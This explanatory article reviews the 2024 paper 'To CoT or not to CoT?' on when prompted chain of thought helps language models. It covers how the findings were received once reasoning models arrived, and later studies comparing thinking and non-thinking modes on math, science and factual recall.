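# How "To CoT or not to CoT?" has been received since reasoning models appeared

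## What did the paper test, and what did it find?

Chain of thought (CoT) is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its final answer. Given the problem 1856 minus 2, a model can print "1854" immediately, which is called direct answering, or it can write out the subtraction first. Language models produce text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, with a fixed amount of computation for each, so writing a chain of thought gives the model more computation before it answers and lets it use partial results. Until late 2024, people mostly got chains of thought by putting worked examples in the prompt or adding an instruction such as "think step by step". This is prompt-based CoT, and it had become the default for almost any question that seemed to require reasoning.

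On 12 September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that produces a long chain of thought without being asked, and released an early version called o1-preview. o1 learned to do this through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times, a scoring rule grades the attempts, and training makes text like the high-scoring attempts more likely. Math and programming suit this method because a program can check the final answer. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gave few details of the algorithm, but reported that accuracy rose steadily with more training and with more test-time computation (computation spent while answering). On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems with one attempt each, while GPT-4o, which lacks this training, solved 12%. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s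 new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described the new models as a specialized extension of the "think step by step" trick. Models of this type are now called reasoning models.

Six days after that announcement, on 18 September, a group centred on the University of Texas at Austin posted *To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), a study of the older, prompted kind of CoT. The paper combined an analysis of published results with a large set of new experiments, none of which used a reasoning model. It concluded that prompt-based CoT helps mainly on math and symbolic tasks. It appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in 2025.

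### The claim under test

"To CoT or not to CoT?" tested a belief it attributed to many readers of the literature, that CoT beats direct answering on nearly all reasoning problems, whatever their type. To compare types, the paper classed a problem as symbolic if it maps onto a natural, generally agreed formal system, such as arithmetic, first-order logic or a planning language. Formally, some function *f* turns the question *q* into a symbolic expression *S* = *f*(*q*), and a solver then computes the answer from *S*. "12 × 4" meets this definition, but a question from the CommonsenseQA dataset about where on a river one can hold a cup upright and catch water on a sunny day does not. Although a logician could write that question in predicate logic, there is no agreed way to do so.

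Sprague and colleagues treated the distinction as a spectrum, with MuSR, a dataset that some of them had built earlier, in the middle. Its murder mysteries rest on a formal rule (the murderer has motive, means and opportunity), but the reader has to use common sense to judge from a story whether a suspect had a motive. They classed MuSR as soft reasoning, their category for multi-step inference in ordinary language, but also called it "semi-symbolic".

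Their measure throughout is the CoT gain: accuracy with chain of thought minus accuracy with direct answering, in percentage points.

### What the literature showed

For its literature analysis, "To CoT or not to CoT?" started with all 4,642 papers from ICLR 2024 and two language-processing conferences of the same year, and kept the 516 that mentioned chain of thought (CoT) at least twice. A manual search of these for papers that ran both CoT and direct answering on the same model and dataset left 110 papers, with 1,218 comparisons on 264 datasets. Where a paper tried several prompts, the analysis used the best one for CoT and the best one for direct answering. It excluded models fine-tuned for CoT, systems with external tools, and methods that call the model several times per question.

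"To CoT or not to CoT?" sorted its comparisons into 14 task categories, using task descriptions without regard to the scores. CoT raised accuracy by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic and algorithmic tasks, 12.3 on math and 6.9 on logical reasoning. Across all the other categories, average accuracy was 56.1 without CoT and 56.8 with it. The paper does not count that 0.7-point gain as a success for CoT, because CoT uses more computation and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount, for instance by combining the answers to several prompts.

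The largest gain outside the three favoured categories came on BIG-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of mostly algorithmic, arithmetic and logical puzzles. "To CoT or not to CoT?" identifies a symbolic component in several other outliers, such as a navigation task that mostly requires counting steps. Each of these explanations is plausible, but they were found after the gains were known, so they are weaker support than the category averages. The explanation did not fit a few outliers, including a task in which models state how confident they are.

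### The new experiments

Because a literature sample mixes old models, different prompts and whatever datasets researchers chose, "To CoT or not to CoT?" also reports new experiments with 14 models on 20 datasets. The models ranged from Llama 2 7B, a small open model from 2023, to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the strongest available. Most of the results below are zero-shot, meaning the prompt contained an instruction but no worked examples.

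| Category | Examples of datasets | Direct answering (%) | CoT (%) | CoT gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | GSM8K, MATH | 22.6 | 50.2 | 27.6 |
| Symbolic | FOLIO, BIG-Bench Hard | 45.2 | 56.1 | 10.9 |
| Knowledge | MMLU, ARC | 73.3 | 77.5 | 4.2 |
| Soft reasoning | MuSR, law school admission questions | 58.3 | 60.3 | 2.0 |
| Commonsense | CommonsenseQA, StrategyQA | 74.8 | 75.7 | 0.9 |

For example, CoT raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 58.8% to 95.8% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, but lowered it from 87.3% to 86.5% on CommonsenseQA.

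"To CoT or not to CoT?" checked several ways this comparison could fail. A model might ignore the instruction to answer at once, so the paper measured where in each output the answer began. With direct prompts, the answer nearly always began within the first 60 characters, compared with several hundred or more with CoT. Switching among four common wordings of the CoT instruction, tested on one model, made little difference. Adding worked examples to the prompt changed the size of some gains but hardly changed which datasets benefited. The one exception was a part of MuSR about assigning people to tasks, where the gain from CoT for Llama 3.1 70B went from slightly negative to 25.6 points once the prompt included an example.

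The average gains from CoT on knowledge, soft reasoning and commonsense are positive but small enough that they could be noise. These categories include 13 datasets, which makes 182 comparisons across 14 models. "To CoT or not to CoT?" tested each comparison by resampling the questions, with a significance threshold of 0.00027, the usual 5% divided by 182 to allow for the number of tests. CoT gave a significant gain in 59 comparisons, about 32%. Of those, 26 were on MMLU and MMLU Pro, two broad multiple-choice exams with subjects from law to physics. Ten models gained significantly on StrategyQA and six on MuSR, both designed to have questions that need several steps.

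The best summary of this test is "mostly no", the paper's own phrase, rather than "never". The threshold is strict enough that a true gain of two or three points on a dataset of a few hundred questions would usually miss it, so the 123 comparisons that fell short do not establish that CoT had no effect in them.

### The equals sign

MMLU and MMLU Pro count as knowledge tests, but they supplied nearly half of the significant gains from CoT. "To CoT or not to CoT?" proposed that the math questions in them might explain this. Subject labels were too coarse to check, because a question filed under business may require calculating compound interest. The paper therefore used a simple classifier, trained to predict from the words of a question and of the model's chain of thought where CoT would turn a wrong answer into a right one. Checking only whether the question or the chain contained "=" worked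 as well as the whole classifier.

"To CoT or not to CoT?" reports in its introduction that as much as 95% of the gain from CoT on MMLU comes from questions with an equals sign. Suppose, for illustration, that CoT raises accuracy on an exam by 4 points, and that the 10% of questions with an equals sign supply 95% of that gain. Those questions contribute 3.8 of the 4 points, so accuracy on them rises by 38 points. Accuracy on the other 90% of questions rises by only about 0.2 points.

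The actual share varies widely by model, and 95% is near the top of the range. On MMLU it runs from 9.8% for Llama 2 7B to 100% for Qwen 2 7B, with a median of about 62% and 57.6% for GPT-4o. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4o gains roughly 23 points on questions with an equals sign and 2 points on the rest. On MMLU Pro, where about four in ten questions involve "=", the share varies less between models, with a median of about 89% and 96.7% for GPT-4o.

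The gain is therefore concentrated in questions where "=" appears, though the abstract's statement that accuracy on the remaining MMLU questions is "almost identical" fits some models better than others. Because the "=" may appear only in the chain of thought, applying the rule requires the model to write one first. This makes the rule more useful for explaining where the gain came from than for predicting it.

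### Planning and execution

To explain why CoT would help with equations and little else, "To CoT or not to CoT?" splits the solution of a symbolic problem into two stages. Planning turns the question into a formal specification, and execution carries it out. One of the paper's GSM8K examples begins with Courtney, who said that there were 48 people, and Kelly, who said that Courtney had overstated the number by 20%. A plan for this part is a short Python program that sets Courtney's figure to 48 and divides it by 1.2. Execution does the division and gets 40.

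They then varied who did what. In two settings the model answered with no separate plan, either directly or with CoT. In the other three it first wrote the Python program. After that it either stated the program's result at once, worked through the program step by step, or handed it to a Python interpreter. The authors also ran everything on GSM8K-Hard, which has the same problems with larger numbers. These are the accuracies for GPT-4o mini, a smaller version of GPT-4o:

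| Setting | GSM8K (%) | GSM8K-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 32.8 | 12.3 |
| Plan, then immediate answer | 39.3 | 17.4 |
| Plan, then CoT | 92.0 | 51.5 |
| CoT alone | 94.2 | 52.2 |
| Plan, then Python | 90.5 | 70.4 |

For one of the four models in the experiment, having a plan raised the GSM8K score by 6.5 points, and working through the plan raised it by another 53. The other three models showed the same pattern, and two of them did slightly worse with only a plan than with no plan. This is good evidence that on arithmetic word problems CoT helps chiefly with execution, by letting the model carry intermediate values forward instead of producing the final answer in one step.

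The comparison with Python is more mixed than the paper's main text suggests. On GSM8K-Hard, the interpreter beat CoT for all four models, by 18 to 26 points. On plain GSM8K, it did so only for the weakest model. The numbers in GSM8K are small, so CoT has little room for arithmetic errors, while a program with a bug scores nothing. The results on the logic datasets are also mixed. There the model wrote its plan in a formal language for Z3, an automated theorem prover. On the simpler deduction problems in the ContextHub dataset, GPT-4o mini scored 59.2% with CoT and 90.7% with the prover. On FOLIO, whose problems are in more natural English, the prover did worse than CoT for every model, and between 17% and 47% of the specifications would not run. Over the whole experiment, the tool beat plain CoT in 12 of 20 pairings.

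"To CoT or not to CoT?" describes CoT as a "poor (but universal) approximation" to symbolic solvers. The approximation is poor because a language model makes mistakes in long written calculations that an interpreter would not make. But CoT needs no formal language or executable program, so it still works when a problem can't be translated into one. On FOLIO, this universality was worth more than a solver's precision. The paper concludes that models should hand symbolic work to a solver where they can, and that CoT elsewhere is often not worth the extra computation.

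### Soft reasoning in the strongest models

CoT improved soft reasoning scores by an average of 2.0 points, but the effect varied widely between models. Qwen 2 7B lost 5 points. GPT-4o rose from 65.9% to 74.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 67.6% to 75.7%, a gain of 8.1 points each. No other model gained as much as 4 points.

One reading is that prompt-based CoT starts to help with ordinary-language reasoning once a model is good enough to use it. If so, an average over 14 models, half of them small, understates what stronger models would gain. The breakdown by dataset makes this less certain. MuSR, the dataset with a formal rule underlying its stories, supplied about three fifths of GPT-4o's gain and over three quarters of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. On reading comprehension questions from the law school admission test, GPT-4o gained 6.7 points and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.4. Two models are too few to show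 a trend, but the pattern is a reason to be careful about applying the averages to later systems.

### The GPQA scores

The zero-shot results for GPQA look wrong. GPQA consists of 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which domain experts wrote to be hard to answer even with web access. Random guessing gets 25%. "To CoT or not to CoT?" counts GPQA as math and reports zero-shot scores between 18% and 29% for all 14 models, with or without CoT. The highest score, 28.3%, belongs to Llama 2 7B, the weakest model on almost everything else. With CoT, GPT-4o scored 23.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 25.4%.

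The developers' figures are more than twice as high. *simple-evals*, OpenAI's public library for testing models, lists 53.1% for the same August 2024 version of GPT-4o, also with zero-shot CoT. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives 59.4% for that model. Developers have an interest in good scores, but Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, lists scores nearly as high on its page *GPT-4o (Aug 2024)*, with 49% for GPT-4o and 54% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

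The choice of questions doesn't seem to explain the gap. Anthropic and Epoch AI used GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions, whereas the paper's percentages fit the full set of 448 (GPT-4o's direct score of 25.9% is 116 out of 448, and no count out of 198 rounds to it). But *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) describes Diamond as the hardest subset, so using it should have lowered their scores. Missing answers don't explain the gap either, because the software that extracts answers found one every time for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A mismatch between the order of the options and the answer key would produce scores like these, and other faults in the set-up might too, but we can only guess at the cause. It seems safe to say that the row measures something other than the models' ability to answer the questions, so it doesn't show whether CoT helps on them.

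The headline result does not depend on GPQA. Its gain was about zero, and without it the average math gain would be about 37 points instead of 27.6. But the paper would lose its hardest test of scientific reasoning, and one of the benchmarks on which OpenAI reported a large improvement for o1, from GPT-4o's 50.6% to 77.3% on the Diamond questions.

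## How was it received, and what have its authors said about reasoning models?

Zayne Sprague, the paper's first author, posted a thread about it on 19 September 2024, a week after OpenAI announced o1. He brought up "strawberries" (Strawberry was o1's code name). He also wrote that the results did not rule out gains from fine-tuning models (training them further on chosen examples) for better CoT, from search, or from systems in which several models work together.

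The paper takes the same position. Its claims cover only prompt-based CoT, and Sprague and colleagues called on researchers to move on to search, interacting agents or models "more heavily fine-tuned for CoT". o1 is a model of the last kind, so its release fits what they called for.

Prompted and trained CoT overlap. "To CoT or not to CoT?" notes that developers already train ordinary chat models to write out their reasoning, and that ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 do so by default on reasoning problems. The experiments therefore measured how much CoT helps models that already had some training in it, though far less than o1.

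Sprague and colleagues also left open why CoT did so little outside symbolic tasks. They suggested that models may lack useful ways of deliberating, such as working through a multiple-choice question by elimination, and would improve if training instilled them. Alternatively, the data from which models first learn language may impose a more basic limit. A reasoning model could gain on common-sense questions where a prompted model does not if the first explanation is right, but more training in reasoning would not help much if the second is.

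Its authors were fairly hopeful about CoT in general. They cited theoretical work showing that intermediate text extends what a transformer (the type of network behind these models) can do, and took it as a sign that better forms of CoT were possible. They were more cautious about methods that call a model many times per question, because these use much more computation and simple techniques sometimes do as well in careful tests.

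The paper's experiments were also limited to English-language models and left out those specialised for math. They included little long-horizon planning, where a model has to work out a long series of actions. The authors explained that they saw less complex planning in tasks posed purely in language, and that other researchers were already debating at length whether CoT helps with planning.

Greg Durrett, the last-listed author, does not appear to have published a separate statement on how the findings apply to reasoning models. All ten authors share the positions in the paper.

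### How the claim got shorter

Sprague's thread opened with the claim that CoT is unnecessary for "95% of MMLU". This misstates the paper's figure, which is a share of the gain from CoT and not of the questions. The paper found that up to 95% of that gain comes from questions with an equals sign.

On MMLU Pro, questions with an equals sign made up 39.6% of the exam but supplied 97.6% of Llama 3.1 70B's gain from CoT. These figures support skipping CoT on the questions without an equals sign, which are about 60% of the exam, not on 97.6% of it.

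About 90% of MMLU questions have no equals sign, so Sprague's number happens to be close to a defensible one. Even on those questions, some models, including GPT-4o, gain a little from CoT.

The title also shortens the claim by leaving out the word "prompting". The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, has a link post to Sprague and colleagues' paper under its full title, "Chain-of-thought helps mainly on math and symbolic reasoning". Someone who reads only the title could easily apply the claim to o1. The abstract on the paper's ICLR page is clearer, since it begins with "Chain-of-thought (CoT) via prompting".

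A year later the paper also appeared in teaching about reasoning models. In *Reasoning*, a lecture for an advanced course at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, O'Connor (2025) presents it under the heading "Large Reasoning Model". It comes between a 2022 paper on CoT prompting and an account of how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1. This order makes historical sense because prompted CoT came first. The slides reproduce the abstract, so students could see that the study was about prompting, but O'Connor doesn't point out on any slide that it tested no reasoning models.

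### An objection based on exam questions

A commenter on the Hugging Face page for Sprague and colleagues' paper disputed its main conclusion. The commenter cited the Open CoT Leaderboard, which publicly compares models with and without CoT on AGIEval, a collection of questions from exams for people. Its results, the commenter wrote, suggested that CoT "helps strongly with non-mathematical reasoning tasks". The commenter thought results on MMLU might differ because it may test mostly knowledge, or because models may have seen its answers during training (contamination). The commenter gave no figures.

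AGIEval includes the law school admission test (LSAT), and the paper reports results for three sections of it. These are the CoT gains in percentage points, without worked examples in the prompt:

| LSAT section | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | −0.4 | 6.7 | 0.4 |
| Logical reasoning | −0.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Analytical reasoning | 2.1 | 7.8 | 4.4 |

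On the first two sections, CoT made almost no difference on average. In tests of ten of the models with worked examples in the prompt, CoT lowered accuracy by about 3.5 points on reading comprehension and 1.4 on logical reasoning. The reading comprehension result is weak evidence, though, because six of those ten models wrote fewer than 250 characters on average before answering.

The LSAT's analytical reasoning section consists of puzzles. In one, the solver must work out who can give a report on which day, given eight students, six slots and a list of rules. Such puzzles aren't mathematical, but they are easy to express in formal logic. The paper classifies the whole LSAT as soft reasoning, which seems wrong for this section by the paper's own definition of a symbolic task. A large gain on these puzzles would support the paper's conclusion, which covers symbolic reasoning as well as math.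 But the gains in the table are small, and no model got more than 39% of these five-option questions right.

The LSAT results therefore give the objection little support, though GPT-4o is a partial exception. The leaderboard may have used different models, prompts or AGIEval tasks, so both sets of results could be correct.

The authors would accept the commenter's point about knowledge, since they class MMLU as a knowledge test. But the point doesn't help the objection much, because MMLU is one of the few datasets outside math and logic where CoT gave significant gains. The results that most need explaining are on tests such as CommonsenseQA, where CoT gave almost no gain.

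Contamination is the more serious concern. A model that has memorised an answer can give it without reasoning, so direct answering would look better than it should and the CoT gain would shrink. Sprague and colleagues list this as a limitation and give four reasons to trust their general conclusions anyway:

- The models include small ones, which can memorise less.
- Models answer some datasets, such as GSM8K-Hard, so badly without CoT that they are unlikely to have memorised them.
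- The experiments include recent datasets, namely MuSR and BiGGen Bench, a test with free-form answers.
- The literature analysis covers older models, trained at various times.

These are good reasons to believe that the gains on math are real, but they are less convincing as evidence that the gains elsewhere are small. On MuSR, CoT added roughly 10 points on the murder mysteries and 8.5 on questions about where people think objects are, although it lowered scores on assigning people to tasks. Contamination of the older datasets would produce larger gains on a newer one like MuSR. But MuSR's formal rules could also explain its gains, and the average gain on BiGGen Bench was under one point. Some of the older tests are also too easy to show a large gain. GPT-4o scored 98.1% on the easier part of ARC by answering directly, so CoT could have added at most 1.9 points.

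### SkillFactory

In *SkillFactory*, Sprague, Lu and colleagues (2025) turned to training models to reason. Three of the six authors (Sprague, Manya Wadhwa and Durrett) had worked on the 2024 paper, which the new one does not cite. Sprague and colleagues write that reasoning models differ from other language models in using skills such as checking an answer and trying again, which makes their outputs much longer. They credit many of the major recent gains in reasoning to drawing out these skills. Some researchers argue that reasoning models face fundamental limits as problems get more complex. Sprague and colleagues reply that a model that has learned the skills properly can explore possible solutions and abandon those that fail.

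Reinforcement learning can strengthen a skill that a model already shows now and then, but it has little to work with if the skill never appears. Developers often get around this by distillation, in which they first train the model on the outputs of a stronger one. SkillFactory instead makes the examples from the model's own outputs:

1. The model attempts each question 64 times, using four different CoT prompts, and a program compares its answers with the known one.
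2. The model writes four critiques of each attempt, each ending in a verdict on whether the attempt is right. The program keeps only the critiques with the correct verdict.
3. The program joins several attempts and their critiques into one text, with phrases such as "Let me reconsider" between them. Right and wrong attempts appear in random order, except that the last one is always right.

Fine-tuning on these texts teaches the model the pattern of attempting, checking and retrying. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to use the pattern well.

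In the main experiment, the authors trained Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small open model, on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines numbers to reach a target. For example, given 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 22, one solution is 3 × 5 + 7. They used only puzzles with three numbers for training, 4,000 to make the examples and another 1,000 for reinforcement learning (RL). They then tested the model on puzzles with four to six numbers and on five other tasks, including two word puzzles.

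They compared SkillFactory with four other ways to train the model. One was RL alone. The other three put a different kind of fine-tuning before the RL: STaR uses the model's own correct solutions without rearranging them, BOLT uses texts that GPT-4o mini wrote by imitating a stronger reasoning model, and distillation uses the outputs of DeepSeek's R1. These are the accuracies in percent:

| Training | Harder Countdown | Multiplication | GSM8K | CommonsenseQA | Average of all six tasks |
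|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 1.9 | 29.8 | 59.2 | 55.7 | 27.3 |
| SkillFactory, before RL | 2.8 | 32.4 | 59.1 | 47.1 | 25.5 |
| RL alone | 15.8 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 62.6 | 31.9 |
| STaR, then RL | 9.7 | 23.2 | 68.6 | 60.5 | 30.2 |
| BOLT, then RL | 13.7 | 26.6 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 33.0 |
| R1 distillation, then RL | 21.2 | 37.1 | 72.9 | 63.8 | 35.9 |
| SkillFactory, then RL | 25.1 | 35.0 | 68.2 | 60.8 | 35.7 |

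Training on the rearranged examples did little by itself, and the average score fell. But it gave reinforcement learning a better starting point, and SkillFactory scored 9.3 points higher than RL alone on the harder Countdown puzzles. SkillFactory and STaR both train on text from the same model, but STaR's examples have no critiques or retries, and it scored 15.4 points lower than SkillFactory on those puzzles. On average, SkillFactory did about as well as distillation from R1, without needing a stronger model.

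The model's skill at checking its own answers carried over to other tasks, but imperfectly. Its verdicts were scored with F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for a perfect judge. On three-number Countdown, the model scored 0.96 at identifying right answers and 0.92 at identifying wrong ones. On multiplying three-digit numbers, it scored 0.81 for wrong answers but only 0.35 for right ones.

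A second experiment used a larger model, Qwen2.5 7B, and questions from OpenThoughts, a public dataset that Sprague and Durrett had helped create for training reasoning models. Over three math tests and GPQA, RL alone averaged 38.0%. SkillFactory averaged 42.1% with 1,000 examples and 40.6% with 10,000, while distillation from QwQ, another reasoning model, averaged 33.5% with 1,000 and 42.5% with 10,000. On GPQA, the score rose from 53.8% with RL alone to 57.9% with SkillFactory and 10,000 examples. Even 53.8% matches the score OpenAI reported for GPT-4o, which is surprisingly high for such a small model, so it is safer to compare these GPQA scores with each other than with results from elsewhere.

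GPQA tests science questions, and CommonsenseQA is the only test of everyday common sense. SkillFactory scored 60.8% on CommonsenseQA, slightly below the 62.6% for RL alone. RL on number puzzles had raised the score by 6.9 points, which could mean better reasoning or just fewer badly formatted answers. The experiments did not have the models answer directly, without a chain of thought, so they don't measure how much it helped any of them.

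The authors also tested whether the trained models did better with more tokens. They let each model write up to 4,096 tokens, then added a phrase that prompted another attempt and allowed up to 8,192 in total. This raised SkillFactory's score on the harder Countdown puzzles from 17.5% to 22.8%, and the RL-only model's multiplication score from 24.6% to 31.4%. On CommonsenseQA, the SkillFactory model fell from 60.9% to 59.8%, and the RL-only model stayed at 62.8%. Some of the improvement on other tasks came from interrupting models that were stuck repeating the same text.

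## Do the findings hold for models trained to reason?

The 2024 experiments leave open whether training a model to reason makes CoT useful for more kinds of question. In *Why reasoning models will generalize*, published in Interconnects in January 2025, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that the gains would spread well beyond code and math. He thought that CoT suits the way language models process information, and that the new training could teach them to spend more computation on harder problems, which should be useful almost anywhere. He expected "ample evidence" by the end of 2025, though he also thought that standard models would match the new ones on some tasks at a lower price.

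Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has said that thinking longer doesn't help with some questions, and gave the capital of Bhutan as an example. The intuition is that a model either has the fact or doesn't, so there is nothing to work out.

OpenAI's first results for o1 gave some support to both views. The company reported that o1 beat GPT-4o in 54 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, most of which are not math. But when people compared answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o, they strongly preferred o1-preview for data analysis, coding and math, and did not prefer it for some natural-language tasks. None of this isolates the effect of CoT, because o1 and GPT-4o were trained differently. Some of Lambert's evidence has the same weakness. He noted that DeepSeek's R1 had reached the top of a leaderboard for creative writing and humor, but R1 differs from the other models there in much more than its CoT.

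### What a fair comparison needs

A cleaner test compares the same model in thinking mode, where it writes its trained CoT before answering, and in non-thinking mode, where it skips the CoT. Both modes use the same weights (the numbers learned in training), so the same learned information is available in each. But the test also requires the model to answer directly in non-thinking mode, and often it doesn't.

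Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, measured this for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. On the 2024 AIME, the competition exam on which OpenAI tested o1, the model wrote an average of 4,062 tokens per answer in non-thinking mode. These are its results on that exam, on 500 problems from the MATH dataset, and on the science questions of GPQA:

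| Test | Non-thinking (%) | Thinking (%) | Difference (points) | Tokens, non-thinking | Tokens, thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 82.9 | 92.8 | 9.9 | 958 | 4,384 |
| AIME 2024 | 24.0 | 63.3 | 39.3 | 4,062 | 11,395 |
| GPQA | 47.9 | 59.1 | 11.2 | 1,365 | 7,451 |

With thinking, the model made 58% fewer errors on MATH500 and 52% fewer on AIME, a harder math test, compared with 22% fewer on the science test GPQA. Its score rose slightly more on GPQA than on MATH500, but it already got most of MATH500 right and had little room to improve. The error reductions resemble the 2024 pattern of large gains in math and smaller ones elsewhere, although many GPQA questions also require calculation and none of the three tests covers common sense.

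The non-thinking scores come from answers that usually include reasoning, so they don't measure direct answering. The example prompt that Wang and colleagues print tells the model to "reason step by step", and in its non-thinking reply the model numbers its steps and at one point says that something is wrong. They also had another language model classify answers from three sizes of Qwen3, and it found reasoning in 92% to 100% of the non-thinking answers. The table therefore compares trained CoT with something close to prompt-based CoT, and the full gain over direct answering is probably larger than the table shows, at least in math.

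A second experiment shows how much the apparent benefit of thinking can depend on how much a model still reasons in non-thinking mode. Wang and colleagues trained an older model, Qwen2.5 7B, to have both modes, using two recipes. On the science and math subjects of MMLU, both versions scored about 84.7% in thinking mode. With the original recipe, the model wrote 2,014 tokens in non-thinking mode and scored 81.0%, so thinking appeared to add less than 4 points. With a recipe designed to suppress reasoning in non-thinking mode, it wrote 957 tokens and scored 60.6%, so thinking appeared to add 24 points. The recipes also differed in the amount and order of training data, which may explain some of the drop.

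### Recalling facts

Simple factual questions avoid much of this problem, since the answer is a name or a date, with little working to show. They are also where we would least expect thinking to help. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and asked for only the answer.

They separated storing a fact from recalling it. To check whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name and had it supply the name by completing the sentence or answering a question. To check recall, they asked four questions without the passage, two in each direction. For example, a model might have to say where Oasis played its first gig, and which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. The model attempted each question eight times, and a fact counted as known only if more than half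 of the gradable answers to each of the four questions were right.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall roughly 25% to 33% of them without thinking and 11% to 12% with it. The gains were largest for obscure facts. Thinking raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points (from 63.3% to 83.4%) for those from the least-viewed fifth of pages, and by 11.3 points (from 84.6% to 95.9%) for those from the most-viewed fifth. These figures add the facts that the model recalled only with thinking but don't subtract any that it recalled only without thinking, so the net gains are somewhat smaller.

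Brown's example still holds, since a strong model presumably recalls the capital of Bhutan at once, and thinking can't improve on a right answer. But the point doesn't extend to factual questions in general, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it when asked.

### How thinking helps recall

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tried to find out why in "Thinking to Recall". Two of them also worked on "Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?", so the studies aren't fully independent. They ran Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with thinking on and off, on 1,000 questions from each of two factual tests, SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. Their main measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right, with *k* up to 100. Thinking raised pass@k for every model on both tests, often by more at high *k* than on the first attempt.

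The gain from thinking may not come from breaking questions into steps. About 90% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions need only one fact, and thinking helped no more on the questions that the dataset marks as needing reasoning or several steps than on the others. Few questions were marked this way, so this comparison could miss a moderate difference.

Gekhman and colleagues found evidence for two other mechanisms. The first is extra computation, which helps regardless of what the text contains. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's chain of thought with the sentence "Let me think." repeated to the same length, then had the model answer. Accuracy on the first attempt rose from 20.6% without thinking to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. To test whether the model did better only because it had more training in thinking mode, they also tried the sentence just once.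 The longer filler did consistently better, which suggests that the computation itself helps. On SimpleQA-Verified, the benefit grew up to about 2,048 tokens of filler and then declined.

The other mechanism is priming, in which writing down related facts makes the right one easier to recall. To test this, Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts from each chain of thought, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with thinking off. The model did considerably better with these facts than with meaningless text of similar length, so their content helped. For example, with thinking off, the model failed to name the tenth king of Nepal but answered correctly when given a list of the kings that left out the tenth.

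Gekhman and colleagues attribute most of the gain to priming. This seems right for high *k*, where filler fell well short of real thinking. It is less clear for the first attempt, which matters more to someone who asks a question once. In a separate analysis, they report that Gemini 2.5 Flash's ordinary accuracy with thinking is 27.9% on SimpleQA-Verified and 56.9% on EntityQuestions. If those figures are comparable with the ones above, meaningless filler accounted for more than three quarters of the first-attempt gain.

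Priming also has a risk, because the model can invent the facts it writes down. Gekhman and colleagues checked these facts with a search-enabled model. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of final answers were right when all the checked facts were correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was wrong. Most of that gap may arise because hard questions lead to both wrong facts and wrong answers. When they compared attempts at the same question, the difference was smaller but in the same direction.

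### Is this a contradiction?

These results seem to conflict directly with "To CoT or not to CoT?", where CoT added only 4.2 points on knowledge tests, but the test format may explain the difference. MMLU, MMLU Pro and ARC are multiple-choice tests, so the model only has to recognise the right answer rather than produce it.

Calderon and colleagues have some evidence that this distinction matters. Most models were worse at recalling a fact when the question reversed the order in which Wikipedia gives it. With four options to choose from, reversed questions were no harder, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. If thinking mainly helps a model find an answer that it would recognise anyway, it should help much less when the answer is among the options. This explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test, which would compare how much thinking helps on the same facts with and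 without options. Calderon and colleagues ran the multiple-choice questions with and without thinking, but they analysed the effect of thinking on the open questions.

The 2024 measurements can still be correct, but they don't show that CoT is useless for knowledge questions. The recall studies also weaken the idea that CoT helps only by carrying out symbolic steps, since a question like where Oasis first played has no intermediate values to keep track of.

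### Prompted and trained reasoning compared

The question format may not be the whole explanation, since the recall studies also tested newer models and mostly trained CoT. Calderon and colleagues included some models without a thinking mode, and used prompt-based CoT for those. The table shows the share of all facts that selected models recalled directly, and the further share that they recalled only with CoT:

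| Model | Kind of CoT | Recalled directly (%) | Recalled only with CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Trained | 61.6 | 21.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Trained | 72.2 | 14.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Trained | 66.4 | 13.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | Prompted | 65.7 | 10.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | Prompted | 36.2 | 8.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Prompted | 10.4 | 3.6 |

When answering directly, GPT-4.1 recalled about as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro. A CoT prompt added 10.3 points, not far below the 13.0 that Gemini 2.5 Pro gained from trained thinking. This suggests that prompt-based CoT can also help strong models with open factual questions, and that the 2024 tests may have missed this because they showed the answer options.

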